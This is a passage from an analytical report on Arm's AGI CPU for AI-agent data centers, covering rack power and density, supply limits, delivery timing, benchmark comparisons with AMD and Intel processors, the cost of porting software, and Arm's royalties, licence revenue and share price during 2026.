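| Cores per kilowatt of rated power | 227 | 228 |
| Memory modules, at 12 per processor | 720 | 4,032 |

The processors take half of the rated power in both racks, and memory probably takes a large share of the rest. If each memory module draws 10 watts, memory would add about 7 kW to the air-cooled rack and 40 kW to the liquid-cooled one. That would leave 11 kW and 59 kW for networking, storage, cooling, power supply losses and a safety margin. If an operator raised the chips' power limit to the 420 watts in Arm's product brief, the processors alone would take about 70 percent of either rack's rating.

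Liquid cooling saves floor space but hardly changes the number of cores per kilowatt of rated power. The 120 million cores that Haas expects per gigawatt would fill about 2,600 liquid-cooled racks or 14,700 air-cooled ones, and the total rated power would be almost the same. Liquid cooling therefore helps an operator short of space much more than one short of electricity.

Supermicro also has a narrower liquid-cooled rack, but Arm has given three different capacities for it. Ramachandran put it at 168 processors, while Arm gave both 152 and 128 in October. Each server in the rack holds eight processors, so the rack would hold 21, 19 or 16 servers. Supermicro may have needed some of the space for power or network equipment, or it may offer more than one version. With 128 processors, the rack would have 17,408 cores.

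### What limits production

Arm can sell only as many processors as its scarcest component allows. If it has wafers for 500,000 chips but substrates for 400,000, it can finish only 400,000, and more wafers wouldn't raise that number. Test capacity can also limit sales, because each large processor takes time on an expensive machine and Arm can't ship one it hasn't tested.

On Arm's July call, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya asked why the company couldn't secure another $1 billion of supply, given that the market was worth $50 billion and there were several foundries to choose from. Haas answered that many companies were struggling to get even $50 million more. He said memory, test equipment, substrates and wafers were in short supply, and that CPU makers with their own factories couldn't meet demand either.

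Changing foundries would have been slow, because engineers lay out a chip for one particular manufacturing process, in this case TSMC's N3P. To use another company's factory, Arm would have had to redo much of that work, order new samples and repeat the testing. The shortage might have ended before the chips were ready.

Haas worried more about the supply of memory than of processors. Memory is a different problem because the customer or server maker has to buy it separately. Filling every memory channel on 500,000 AGI CPUs would take six million modules. A customer could install only six modules per processor and add the rest later, but the 136-core version would then have 3.1 GB/s of memory bandwidth per core, which is below Awad's ideal range.

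A customer with limited memory also has to decide which servers to put it in. It might supply head nodes first, because expensive accelerators would otherwise stand idle, and postpone the racks of CPUs for agents. Arm hopes to sell the most chips for those racks, which use far more AGI CPUs, so the memory shortage could hurt its sales there more than elsewhere.

Child expected supply to loosen in calendar 2028 and 2029. He cited estimates that wafer capacity would grow by 70 to 100 percent, and memory capacity by even more. Arm would need a larger share of that capacity than it has now to reach its targets, because growing chip sales from $2 billion to $15 billion is a 7.5-fold increase, and higher prices would probably account for only part of it.

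### From "locked up" to "very, very tight"

Arm sounded much more optimistic about supply in March. When Loop Capital analyst Ananda Baruah asked whether Arm had enough wafers, Hayes replied that the company had its supply "locked up very well for our ramps into production". He added that the quantities were small for Arm's suppliers, which made it "very easy" for them to help.

Hayes was talking about the production Arm had planned, and by July Arm had secured capacity for it. The shortage affected the additional chips that customers had asked for since. Haas had also warned investors in March of a probable supply crunch, mentioning ordinary memory as well as energy, and said Arm's forecast allowed for it. But Hayes's argument about small quantities was too optimistic, because even a small order is hard to fill when larger customers have already reserved all of a supplier's capacity.

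In September Haas told CNBC that supply rather than demand was still limiting Arm's chip sales (Holloway, 2026, *Arm CEO*). In November Arm said that supply added over the previous 90 days had made it more confident of its sales forecast (羅, 2026, *〈財報〉Arm營收年增27%仍難振信心 權利金收入失色、盤後一度跌3.5%*).

### When customers get the chip

| Date of announcement | What Arm said about delivery |
|---|---|
| 24 March 2026 | Customers have samples, and production will begin by the end of the year |
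| 29 July 2026 | Several customers have received "initial product", and shipping will start "at the end of this year" |
| 4 November 2026 | The first commercial deliveries should take place between January and March 2027 |

The November date comes from Arm's results for the July to September quarter, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润降45%* (2026). Arm's newsroom headlines up to 21 November include an announcement that the AGI CPU is coming to Oracle's cloud, but no announcement that commercial deliveries have begun.

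Whether this is a delay depends on which March statement one uses. Awad promised "production by the end of this year". He was speaking a week before the end of Arm's fiscal year, so he must have meant calendar 2026. Turning a blank wafer into a tested processor takes several months on an advanced process, so TSMC would have to start making the chips in 2026 for Arm to deliver them between January and March 2027. Arm could therefore keep Awad's promise without delivering any commercial orders in 2026.

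Arm's press release was more ambitious, saying that early systems were already available and that broader availability would follow in the second half of 2026, according to IT-Online. If the first commercial chips arrive in 2027, Arm will have missed that target, by up to three months if it keeps to its new schedule. SiliconANGLE reported at the launch that Lenovo and others were already shipping servers with the chip, which can only have been true of early systems.

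Child's July statement is ambiguous because he didn't say whether he meant the calendar year or the fiscal year. Wang (2026), in *Arm readies AGI CPU shipments, eyes 3Q stream in fiscal 2028*, took it as the end of calendar 2026, which would mean the date slipped again between July and November. Child more likely meant the fiscal year, which ends in March 2027, because on the same call Arm gave its expected margin on the chip for "Q4 of this year", meaning January to March, and for the following year. If he meant the fiscal year, Arm had already settled on the later date by July.

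The delay has little effect on Arm's sales forecast, since Child had never expected material revenue from the chip before April 2027. It matters more to customers who planned to install servers in 2026. Those who want Supermicro's 336-processor rack will have to wait until at least April 2027, even if Arm delivers its first commercial chips on time.

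## Performance against Intel and AMD processors

At the launch, Arm claimed that a rack of AGI CPUs would deliver more than twice the performance of a rack of the latest x86 processors. Arm compares racks because each one has a fixed supply of power and cooling. A rack of processors that use less power can deliver more performance even if each processor is no faster, because the rack can hold more of them.

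### The estimate from March

In the notes to his launch post, Awad attributed the figure to Arm's internal estimates for a full rack running "industry-standard workloads", but he named neither the workloads nor the x86 processor. SiliconANGLE's *Arm launches 136-core AGI CPU for data centers* (2026) described the claim as a comparison with Intel, but Arm's notes mention only x86. In July, Arm's product page still included the claim, with the footnote "Based on estimates".

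Arm gave enough details to narrow down which x86 processor it used for comparison. Its launch slides put 4,352 x86 cores in a 36-kilowatt rack, or exactly 34 processors with 128 cores each. In a post about its reference server, Arm compares the AGI CPU's 300 watts with 500 watts for x86 systems. Intel's Xeon 6980P and AMD's EPYC 9755 both have 128 cores and a 500-watt rating, so Arm probably used one of them.

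Most of the March claim follows from the number of cores. Arm's rack has 8,160 cores, 1.88 times as many as the x86 rack, so each Arm core would have to be only 7 percent faster for the rack to deliver twice the performance. According to The Next Platform, Awad showed a chart at the launch in which an Arm thread did about 1.3 times as much work as an x86 thread. The publication did not know what workload Arm had used. Multiplying the two ratios gives a factor of 2.4.

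With simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which allows two threads per core, the x86 rack could run 8,704 threads, slightly more than Arm's. In Arm's chart, however, SMT slowed each x86 thread and added few threads that the rack could sustain under load.

### Video streams and customer requests

In August Arm described several demonstrations against unnamed x86 servers. In one, Arm's server handled 256 4K video streams without dropping a frame. The x86 server also handled 256, and its performance broke down only above that number. Arm claimed 55 percent more streams per rack for the same power. If both servers carry 256 streams, that advantage comes entirely from fitting more Arm servers into the rack.

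In another video test, the x86 rack slowed down once the operator had allocated more than half of its capacity, while Arm's stayed stable up to 90 percent. SMT may explain this. If the x86 rack counted each thread as a unit of capacity, every core would be running one thread at 50 percent allocation, and any further threads would have to share cores. The test would then show only that two threads sharing a core do less work than two separate cores.

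Arm also estimated that a rack with its chips and Rebellions accelerators could answer about twice as many customer service requests as an x86 rack, using about half the system power. Taken literally, those figures amount to about four times as much work per watt, far more than Arm claimed anywhere else. Arm may have meant half the power for each request.

Outsiders could not use any of this to check the claim. In the spring, xpu.pub's *Arm Chips Are Back, and This Time They Mean Business* pointed out that Arm had neither provided standard benchmarks nor supplied systems for others to test. In late August, Rißka still had no benchmarks from Arm to report.

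### Seven workloads in October

Arm's first detailed results came in October 2026. The AGI CPU was on average 20 percent faster than AMD's EPYC 9755 across seven workloads chosen to represent AI agents, according to *Arm says its AGI CPU delivers nearly 2X the performance per rack* (Uko, 2026). The individual results varied widely. *Az Arm bemutatta új AGI CPU-ját* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) gives four of them, and the last column of the table converts them to performance per rack, with 22 Arm servers or 13 AMD servers in each rack.

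| Workload | What the program does | AGI CPU against EPYC 9755, per chip | Per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | Sorts text into categories | 97% faster | 3.3 times |
| SWE-bench | Tests an agent's fixes to real software | 13% faster | 1.9 times |
| Milvus | Finds documents with similar meanings | 5% slower | 1.6 times |
| MySQL | Reads and updates a database | 12% slower | 1.5 times |
| All seven, on average | | 20% faster | 2.0 times |

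SWE-bench is the benchmark closest to the earlier example of an agent fixing a bug in an online shop. A company that mainly runs coding agents should therefore expect each Arm chip to lead by about 13 percent, if its software behaves like the benchmark. A company whose agents mostly query a MySQL database would get less work from each Arm chip than from each AMD chip.

The average depends heavily on fastText. The other six workloads have a mean lead of only 7 percent if Arm took a simple average, or about 10 percent if it used a geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme results. Without fastText, the lead per rack would be 1.8 or 1.9 times instead of 2.0.

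Arm also grouped the results by type of work. *智能体AI重写CPU考卷* (陶, 2026) gives a lead per rack of 1.7 times for agents' tool calls, 2.2 times for planning and reasoning support, such as vector databases and caches, and 2 times for complete agent tasks. The overall average was 1.99 times. The result for Milvus, a vector database, corresponds to only 1.6 times per rack, so other programs in the planning and reasoning group must have done much better.

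陶 reports the 20 percent lead both per core and per chip. The lead can't be exactly 20 percent on both measures, because Arm's chip has 136 cores and AMD's has 128. A 20 percent lead per chip would be about 13 percent per core, and this reading fits the rack figures better.

### How many agents a core can run

The tests also limited how long an agent could take. Running more agents on each core usually completes more jobs per hour, but each agent then waits longer. Ravi Malhotra, who directs solutions architecture in Arm's cloud AI business, said that one or two agents per core may be enough for software development, because more could make the service too slow. A core can serve more agents if they only open web pages or look up customers' records.

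Starting an agent can also take noticeable time because the CPU first has to prepare a sandbox. Each agent should run in one of these isolated environments, which stop it from reading other customers' data. Arm measured startup speed for new sandboxes, partly prepared ones, and several running on the same core. According to *Arm fits up to 23 AGI CPU servers* (Udinmwen, 2026), the AGI CPU started them up to 45 percent faster than AMD's EPYC 9965.

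The benefit depends on how long the agent's job takes. If AMD's chip needs 200 milliseconds to start a sandbox and Arm's needs 110, an agent that looks up a customer's address in half a second finishes in 610 milliseconds instead of 700. For an agent that spends ten minutes testing software, the difference is negligible.

### Who ran the tests

Arm developed the method with Fujitsu, Meta and OpenAI and published it as a white paper. Signal65, an analysis firm that also tests hardware, produced the comparison with AMD. At a press briefing on 22 October, Malhotra presented Signal65's report as independent research with third-party verification, according to 彦秋 (2026) in *用AGI CPU切入智能体AI基础设施，Arm押注“机架效率”的胜负手*. But HardverFokusz.hu reported that Signal65 tested no hardware itself. Arm most likely ran the tests and Signal65 analyzed the results. It is unclear who paid for the report.

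Signal65 had run its own tests a few months earlier for *Improving AI Inference with AMD EPYC Host CPUs* (2026). It ran AI models on two nearly identical servers with the same GPUs but different CPUs, so that it could attribute any difference in speed to the CPU. A similar test of the AGI CPU would be much stronger evidence than a review of Arm's data. Signal65's president had written in a launch column for TechSpot that Arm's claims needed "a lot of third-party validation" and that his firm was already looking at them.

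The partners have a stake in the results too. Meta helped develop the chip, OpenAI is a customer and Fujitsu licenses Arm's technology. They run or build the kinds of systems the benchmark represents, so their choice of workloads may well be sensible. But neither AMD nor Intel was among the partners, and a processor's maker is usually best able to find the right settings for it.

The four individual results and the AMD server's power figure come from HardverFokusz.hu, which wrongly dates the AGI CPU's launch to October 2024. Its other figures, including the 20 percent average and the maximum of 23 Arm servers per rack, match those Uko, 陶 and Udinmwen reported.

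### How 20 percent becomes a factor of two

Arm and Signal65 used a rack with 24 kilowatts of power. It has room for 21 to 23 Arm servers, but only 13 AMD servers at 1,700 watts each. With 22 Arm servers the calculation is:

1.2 × 22 / 13 = 2.03

Faster chips contribute a factor of 1.2, and the larger number of servers contributes 1.7. Uko calls the rack performance "modeled", so Arm seems to have multiplied server results rather than measuring two full racks.

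The power figures suggest that both servers have two processors. Two EPYC 9755 chips at 500 watts each use 1,000 watts, which leaves 700 for memory, storage, fans and losses in the power supply. For the Arm servers, 24 kilowatts shared among 22 is about 1,090 watts each. Two Arm processors use 600 of those watts, leaving 490 for everything else.

The AMD server therefore uses about 210 watts more outside its processors. Some of this is reasonable, because hotter chips need more cooling and a power supply loses more energy as heat when it delivers more power. Part of it could also come from a different amount of memory or a less efficient chassis, which whoever configured the servers chose. If both servers used 490 watts outside the processors, the rack would hold 16 AMD servers instead of 13.

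The figure of 13 AMD servers is also questionable. Fourteen servers at 1,700 watts each would use 23.8 kilowatts, which is still within the limit. Arm or Signal65 may have reserved some power for network switches, and the comparison is fair if they did the same for the Arm rack. If they didn't, the AMD rack should have one more server.

| Assumption | Arm servers | AMD servers | Arm's lead per rack |
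|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 22 | 13 | 2.0 times |
| AMD servers fill the 24 kilowatts | 22 | 14 | 1.9 times |
| Both servers use 490 watts outside the processors | 22 | 16 | 1.7 times |
| The rack has enough power for 22 of either | 22 | 22 | 1.2 times |

Arm keeps a substantial lead in every case where power is the limit. xpu.pub reached a similar result from the processors' ratings alone, since five 300-watt Arm chips use as much power as three 500-watt EPYCs. Arm's March estimate was less favorable to x86 because it budgeted about 1,060 watts of rack power for each x86 processor, including memory and everything else, compared with 850 in October.

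Rated power is a poor substitute for measured power. A processor may stay well below its limit while a database waits for memory or disks, and that gap could be larger for one chip than for the other. The AGI CPU's 300-watt limit is also only a preset. If Arm ran the speed tests at a higher limit and then counted servers using the 300-watt figure, it would overstate the lead. There is no sign that it did, but measuring both servers' power consumption during each workload would settle the question.

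The choice of AMD chip also affects the comparison. For the sandbox test, Arm used the EPYC 9965, which has 192 smaller cores and the same 500-watt rating as the 9755. That is 2.6 watts per core, compared with 3.9 for the 9755 and 2.2 for the AGI CPU. In a rack of 13 AMD servers, using the 9965 instead of the 9755 would reduce Arm's lead in cores from 80 percent to 20 percent. AMD's smaller cores are slower, so Arm's overall advantage would shrink by less than its lead in cores, but the 9965 is the more obvious rival for a chip that Arm markets for its efficiency.

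Customers also have to pay for the additional servers. If a rack of Arm's chips does twice the work, it needs nine more servers to do it, each with its own memory, which was already scarce. For a fixed amount of work, a customer could replace 1,000 AMD servers with about 833 from Arm, saving 17 percent of the servers and almost half of the power. A company with spare power would care mostly about the number of servers saved and the price of each server.

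### Newer chips from AMD and Intel

AMD launched the EPYC 9755 in October 2024, so it will be more than two years old when Arm makes its first commercial deliveries. According to xpu.pub, AMD planned to ship its successors in 2026, with a new core design called Zen 6. Their code name was Venice, and AMD's *Agentic AI* gives their product name as EPYC 9006. AMD promises they will take performance for agents "to a new level" and says its current EPYC 9005 family, which includes the 9755, already wins.

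AMD chose the workloads for that claim. They include two kinds of MySQL database work, similarity search with the program FAISS, and Redis, which keeps frequently used data in memory. Arm's chip did worst on MySQL in October. If a company's agents split their CPU time evenly between work like MySQL and work like SWE-bench, the AGI CPU and the EPYC 9755 would be almost equal per chip, based on Arm's own results.

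To match the AGI CPU, a Zen 6 chip would have to be 20 percent faster than the 9755. Matching it per rack is harder, because new servers that also used 1,700 watts would have to do twice as much work as the old ones. AMD could also compete by offering complete racks. In October HardverFokusz.hu reported on Helion, a forthcoming rack of Zen 6 CPUs, and on Verano, another group of Zen 6 processors.

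Intel's Clearwater Forest may be a more direct challenge because it also has many small cores that run one thread each. A commenter on Hacker News called Arm's twofold claim "obviously false" because of this chip. The commenter considered its 288 cores roughly equal to Neoverse V3 cores in speed and power use. If so, a rack with a fixed power supply would hold about as many Intel cores as Arm cores, and Arm would have little or no lead.

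The comment includes no measurements, and memory bandwidth could still make a difference. Even if Clearwater Forest had the AGI CPU's 845 GB/s, each of its cores would get 2.9 GB/s, less than half as much as each of Arm's. Intel's chip would have an advantage when a buyer needs as many cores as possible in one server, while Arm's chip would have one when every core needs to read a lot of data.

Arm's next chip will also change the comparison. xpu.pub expects a second AGI CPU in 2027, based on a subsystem called CSS V4. The first generation's lead may therefore be brief, since either Zen 6 or Arm's own replacement could end it.

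### Tests by outsiders

No outside tester appears to have published measurements of an AGI CPU by early December 2026. Part of the difficulty was the lack of an agreed test. Arm, AMD and Intel each have their own benchmark for agents, and these use different programs and combine the results differently. Malhotra told 彦秋 that Arm was offering a method rather than an industry standard, and that a new agent benchmark appeared almost every week or two. He advised customers to look at the results for the programs they use instead of a single score.

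In late October, Tom's Hardware made a first attempt at measuring how much agent work a CPU can do without a GPU (Roach, 2026, *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI*). This helps compare processors, because a fast accelerator can't make up for a slow CPU in the results. It is less useful for deciding how many CPUs to buy, since that depends on how often the agents call the model.

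Testers can also learn from Microsoft's Cobalt 200, which has the same V3 cores and which anyone can rent by the hour in Microsoft's cloud. *How Arm Neoverse CSS-based Microsoft Cobalt 200 virtual machines accelerate cloud* (Nori, 2026) promoted its performance there in November. A company could compare the cores by running its own software on a Cobalt 200 and on a rented AMD server. It couldn't check the factor of two that way, because a cloud customer can't measure how much power the server uses.

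### The cost of moving software

Even a large performance lead is of little use to a company whose software runs only on x86. Programs written in Python or Java often need few changes to run on Arm, because the software that runs them already has an Arm version. For a C++ program, developers have to recompile the code and rewrite any parts that use x86 vector instructions.

Testing can take longer than rewriting. Arm processors can reorder a program's memory reads and writes in more ways than x86 processors can. If two threads share data without proper coordination, the program may run correctly for years on x86 but fail occasionally on Arm. Developers can miss the fault because the program may not fail during a test.

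AI tools can find x86-specific code, write a replacement and correct errors when the program fails to compile. Arm also offers Performix, a tool that helps developers find what slows a program down on its chips. Neither helps much if a company doesn't have the source code for a commercial program, because it then has to wait for the supplier to release an Arm version. Some suppliers of demanding software have done so. Arm says chip design programs from Siemens and Cadence run smoothly on the AGI CPU.

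Meta's port took five engineers 90 days, or about 1.2 person-years, which would cost roughly $500,000 if an engineer costs $400,000 a year. If a company replaced 1,000 AMD servers with 833 Arm servers, its maximum power use would fall from 1.7 to 0.9 megawatts, based on the power figures from October. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and full load, it would save about $550,000 a year, enough to pay for the port in the first year.

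A company with 50 AMD servers would save about $28,000 a year, so the same port would take 18 years to pay for itself. If AI tools halved the engineering work, it would still take nine years. Actual electricity savings would be lower because servers don't run at full load all year, though the company would also need less cooling and fewer servers. Meta's 90 days covered only getting the software to run, and Meta had tried Arm once before.

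Companies that already use Arm-based processors in the cloud, such as SAP, have done most of this work. xpu.pub considers the software that hyperscalers have moved to Arm more important than the processors they have designed.

A company that moves to Arm can keep using x86 as well. Meta, for example, has agreed to invest in AMD's next generation of CPUs, according to Futurum. A large company can send each job to the processor that suits it, and having both gives it more bargaining power over prices. A mixed data center is more of a burden for a smaller company, which has to test its software on both and can't move a running virtual machine from an x86 server to an Arm one.

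### Arm's share of the server market

x86 processors still dominate the market as a whole. Intel and AMD had nearly 90 percent of it in 2025, and Arm-based processors had just passed 10 percent, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce that 彦秋 cites. Arm itself gives a much higher number, saying that nearly half of the computing power shipped to the top hyperscalers in 2025 was Arm-based.

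Arm's figure covers only what the largest cloud companies received that year, so it excludes all other buyers and the millions of x86 servers those companies already had. It also measures "computing power" rather than the number of servers or the money spent on them. If Arm counts cores, for example, one 192-core Graviton5 counts as much as two 96-core x86 processors.

The two figures are hard to reconcile if they count the same thing. If Arm-based chips made up half of the top hyperscalers' purchases and none of anyone else's, an overall Arm share of 10 percent would mean the top hyperscalers bought only a fifth of all server CPUs. If they bought half, Arm's share would be at least 25 percent. TrendForce and Arm are therefore probably using different measures, and TrendForce's is the better guide to how much of the market Arm still has to win.

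Arm's share of the data center market so far comes from its licensees' chips and the hyperscalers' own chips. Arm wants to sell the AGI CPU mostly to companies outside that group, where x86 is strongest.

Arm's best opportunity may be in new AI data centers, where old software matters less and Arm-based servers already lead in spending, by IDC's estimate. TrendForce expects AI servers to go from one CPU for every eight accelerators to one for every two, or even one for each. If that happens, Arm could gain a lot of market share without persuading many companies to replace their existing x86 servers.

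## May to December 2026: orders, results and the share price

In March 2026 Arm expected the AGI CPU to bring in about $1 billion by March 2028. By November the company was increasingly confident of reaching up to $2 billion, although it had not yet delivered a commercial order. Over the same months weak phone sales slowed Arm's royalties, and in the autumn chip stocks fell sharply.

### Demand, supply and orders

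Arm's figures for the chip measure different things. Demand, which Haas also called the "demand pipeline", is what customers say they want, including forecasts they can still change. Secured supply is the production capacity Arm has lined up. A purchase order is a customer's formal request for chips. Arm records revenue only when it delivers them.

| 2026 | Demand for FY2027 and FY2028 | Secured supply | Purchase orders | Revenue outlook |
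|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Over $1 billion | Enough for $1 billion | No figure | About $1 billion |
| May | Over $2 billion | Enough for $1 billion | No figure | $1 billion |
| July | Over $2 billion | Enough for $1 billion, with progress on more | No figure | $1 billion, with more confidence of beating it |
| November | No new figure | More than in July | From several customers, running into 2027 | Up to $2 billion |

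In March Arm told investors it had "line of sight" to more than $1 billion of demand, most of it in FY2028. Six weeks later the figure had more than doubled. Haas said on the May call, transcribed by StatementDog, that some launch customers had raised their forecasts. Other customers, which Arm had not named in March, were asking how soon they could get chips. Many of them already ran software on Arm and could order finished racks from Supermicro, Lenovo or ASRock Rack, so they needed little preparation.

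Child kept the revenue outlook at $1 billion because Arm had supply for only half the demand. Haas said on the same call that Arm was "sold out". The first commercial deliveries were still at least seven months away.

Some reports overstated how firm the demand was. Tom's Hardware described the $2 billion as "commitments", and Oninvest's *Arm's AI chip demand data overshadowed quarterly report* said Arm had received orders for $1 billion in March. Arm had spoken only of demand, and Haas said part of the increase came from forecasts.

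In July Arm (2026) announced that it had secured the manufacturing capacity for the first $1 billion. This was a smaller advance than it sounds, because Haas had said in May that the wafers, memory, packaging and test equipment for $1 billion were already in place. Suppliers' promises may have become contracts in between, but Arm did not explain how the two statements differed. Arm also still put demand at "over $2 billion", though Haas said that it had grown.

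The purchase orders Arm reported in November are the best evidence of sales. The news site iFeng (凤凰网) reported that they came from several customers and extended into calendar 2027, but gave no total value. Arm's FY2028 runs until March 2028, so even orders for the whole of 2027 would not cover the last quarter of that fiscal year. Under the new outlook, revenue will be at most $2 billion while demand is above that, so some customers will have to wait until FY2029 or buy something else.

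Reaching $2 billion would still put Arm about a year ahead of its March plan, which had annual chip sales reaching that level in FY2029.

### When chip sales will appear in the accounts

Child expected "$90-ish million" of chip revenue from January to March 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ARM Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. That would leave about $910 million for FY2028 under the original outlook, or $1.91 billion if Arm reaches $2 billion.

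Arm will report chip sales on a separate line in its accounts once they reach 10 percent of revenue, which Child still expected to happen in FY2028. The first $90 million would be only about 5 percent of the quarter's revenue if the rest of Arm grows by 20 percent. FY2028 begins with the April to June 2027 quarter, and Arm will probably publish those results in late July. With the same growth elsewhere, chip sales would need to reach about $170 million that quarter to pass the threshold. Even the original outlook averages more than that, at $228 million a quarter, but sales may start slowly.

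Investors should get a better forecast before then. On Arm's July call, Child promised to update the outlook for the first deliveries and for FY2028 when the company reports its October to December results. Arm published the previous year's results for that quarter in early February.

Arm also has to pay its suppliers, possibly well before customers pay for the chips. At a gross margin of 40 percent, chips that sell for $2 billion would cost $1.2 billion to make. Arm can cover that with the $3.62 billion in cash and short-term investments it had at the end of September.

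### Licences up, royalties slowing

Arm's existing business grew throughout this period, but the growth came increasingly from licences.

| Quarter in 2026 | Total revenue | Licences and other | Royalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $1.49 billion, up 20% | $819 million, up 29% | $671 million, up 11% |
| April–June | $1.29 billion, up 22% | $574 million, up 23% | $715 million, up 22% |
| July–September | $1.44 billion, up 27% | $773 million, up 50% | $670 million, up 8% |

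Royalties rose by only $50 million, from $620 million in the same quarter of the previous year (Arm, 2025). Licences accounted for about 84 percent of revenue growth. Hsiao (2026) stressed this imbalance in *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties*, because royalties recur as licensees keep shipping chips.

Because licence revenue fluctuates so much, Arm also publishes annualized contract value, which spreads the value of its licence contracts evenly over time. This grew by 22 percent in the March quarter, 13 percent in the June quarter and 12 percent in the September quarter, when it reached $1.79 billion. By this measure, the licensing business was growing much more slowly than the 50 percent jump in licence revenue.

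Analysts had expected $721 million of royalties and $625 million of licence revenue, according to 羅. Arm also missed its own royalty forecast from July, when Child predicted growth in the low teens.

The main cause was the price of memory. Phone makers paid more for it and started raising their prices, so people bought fewer phones. At first Child expected this to hurt only cheap phones, but by July he was seeing an effect on mid-range and expensive models too. Arm had been making up for lower phone sales with the higher royalty rates on its newer designs. For example, if phone sales fall by 12 percent and the average royalty per phone rises by 15 percent, royalties still grow by about 1 percent. Royalties could shrink if sales fell further or phone makers switched to the new designs more slowly.

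Data center royalties doubled, but that did not keep total royalties growing quickly. If data centers supplied more than 8 percent of Arm's royalties a year earlier, the doubling added over $50 million, and all other royalties combined must have fallen. If data centers supplied 15 percent, the others would have fallen by about 8 percent. Royalties from cars, robots and other machines rose by 50 percent, so the weakness was probably in phones and consumer devices.

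Licensees reported more than 10 billion Arm-based chips in the quarter, 1.5 billion more than a year earlier. The number of chips grew about 18 percent, more than twice as fast as royalties, so the average royalty fell from about 7.3 cents to 6.7 cents per chip. Royalties on a billion extra controllers for household appliances can't replace those on many expensive phone processors. The averages are rough, because licensees may report chips later than Arm estimates the royalties on them.

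Data center royalties may not keep doubling either. Arm says the share of Arm-based servers at the top hyperscalers rose from 15 percent in 2024 to more than 50 percent in 2025, and it expects the share to exceed 60 percent by the end of 2026. A share above half can't double again, so further growth will have to come mostly from hyperscalers buying more CPUs, or from higher royalties on each one.

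In May, Child expected royalties to grow by about 20 percent in FY2027, but in July he lowered his forecast to the high teens. Royalties grew by about 15 percent in the first half. To reach 17 percent for the year, they would need to grow by about 19 percent in the second half. Child expected growth to return to 20 percent in FY2028, helped by a recovery in phones.

This matters for the AGI CPU because royalties are much more profitable than chips. Royalties in the September quarter were $51 million below analysts' expectations. A year of such shortfalls would cost Arm about $200 million of nearly pure profit, half the gross profit it would earn on an additional $1 billion of chips.

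Arm's net profit fell by 45 percent to $130 million under standard accounting rules, but rose by 36 percent to $566 million on its adjusted measure. Operating profit rose by 23 percent under the standard rules, so the fall in net profit must have come from taxes, investments or other items outside the main business. Adjusted operating costs grew by 19 percent, more slowly than revenue, so Arm was getting some of the benefit it had promised investors from its earlier hiring.

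### How much SoftBank pays

SoftBank pays Arm about $200 million a quarter under a contract for technology and design work, which Arm counts as licence revenue. The table excludes those payments from both years to show how fast the rest of Arm's licensing revenue grew.

| Quarter in 2026 | SoftBank's payments | Share of licence revenue | Growth in licence revenue | Growth without SoftBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
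| April–June | $193 million | 34% | 23% | About 12% |
| July–September | $209 million | 27% | 50% | About 67% |

SoftBank's payments accounted for $67 million of the $107 million increase in licence revenue in the June quarter. In the September quarter, its payments rose by only $31 million, while other customers added more than $220 million.

Arm still depends on the contract for about 14 percent of its total revenue. If SoftBank ended the project, Arm would lose around $800 million a year in revenue, almost as much as the original outlook for AGI CPU sales in FY2028, though it would also save the cost of the design work. Child expected the payments to stay at about $200 million a quarter for the rest of FY2027.

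### The share price after March

Arm's shares closed at about $157 on 25 March, the day after the launch. On 15 May they were down more than 5 percent before the market opened, at $215.80, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻's *Arm盘后跌超4%* (2026). This implies that they closed above $227 the day before, about 45 percent higher than on 25 March.

| Date in 2026 | Arm's shares | News at the time |
|---|---|---|
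| 25 March | Up 16.4%, to about $157 | Sales targets for the chip |
| 6 May, after hours | Between 6% up and more than 9% down | Demand doubles, but the revenue outlook stays at $1 billion |
| 15 May, before opening | Down more than 5%, to $215.80 | No results from Arm |
| 10 June, before opening | Down more than 4% | Memory and optical networking stocks also fall |
| 16 and 17 July, before opening | Down more than 5% each day | No results from Arm |
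| 4 November, after hours | Down 3.5% to just over 4% | Royalties miss expectations |

Accounts of how Arm's share price reacted to the July results conflict. TIKR's *ARM Stock Jumps 6.3%* attributes a rise to demand for the chip, while ServerNews' *Arm объявила о растущем спросе на её процессор для ЦОД* (2026) says the shares fell because Arm expected weaker phone royalties. Both explanations fit what Arm announced, and the articles may describe different trading sessions. Prices before the opening and after hours come from relatively few trades, so they can differ from the next closing price.

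The effect of Arm's news on its share price is harder to separate from that of the wider market in November. The Philadelphia index of chip stocks fell by more than 3 percent on 4 November before Arm published its results, 羅's news site reported. The Dow Jones index rose by nearly 1,570 points that day, so investors were selling chip stocks in particular. Some feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centers.

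Arm's results probably caused most of the after-hours drop in its share price. Weak phone sales were a problem for other companies too. Shares in Qualcomm, one of Arm's largest customers, fell by more than 5 percent after a disappointing forecast. Wheatley (2026) reported in *The chips are down* that Arm and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries did little better.

The fall was much wider the next day, 5 November, when the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5 percent, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Over October and November the Philadelphia index lost a quarter of its value, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). A $200 share that followed the index would have fallen to $150 without any bad news about the company. Arm's losses that autumn are therefore weak evidence that investors had changed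 their minds about the AGI CPU.

### Why analysts disagreed

After the May results, analysts' average rating for Arm was a "moderate buy", according to MarketBeat. The case for buying the shares is that the market is growing rapidly and that Arm could sell more chips than it could get made. AMD raised its estimate of the 2030 CPU market from $120 billion in early May to $220 billion in July.

When Vivek Arya of Bank of America pointed out in May that AMD expected to keep half of the growing market, Haas joked that AMD, Intel and Arm each had 50 percent. He predicted that Arm would have the largest share by the end of the decade, but he was counting licensees' processors such as Graviton and Vera, which earn Arm only a royalty.

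The AGI CPU will have a small market share at first. Mercury Research, which tracks processor sales, told Tom's Hardware that Arm's share would stay in the low single digits even if it sold $2 billion of chips in two years. Arm's own figures imply a similar share. If the $50 billion market of FY2026 grows by 15 percent a year, $1.91 billion would be about 3 percent of it in FY2028. Futurum Research's *Arm Q1 FY 2027* (2026) said that the chip could change Arm's role in data centers but that supply and execution still limited it.

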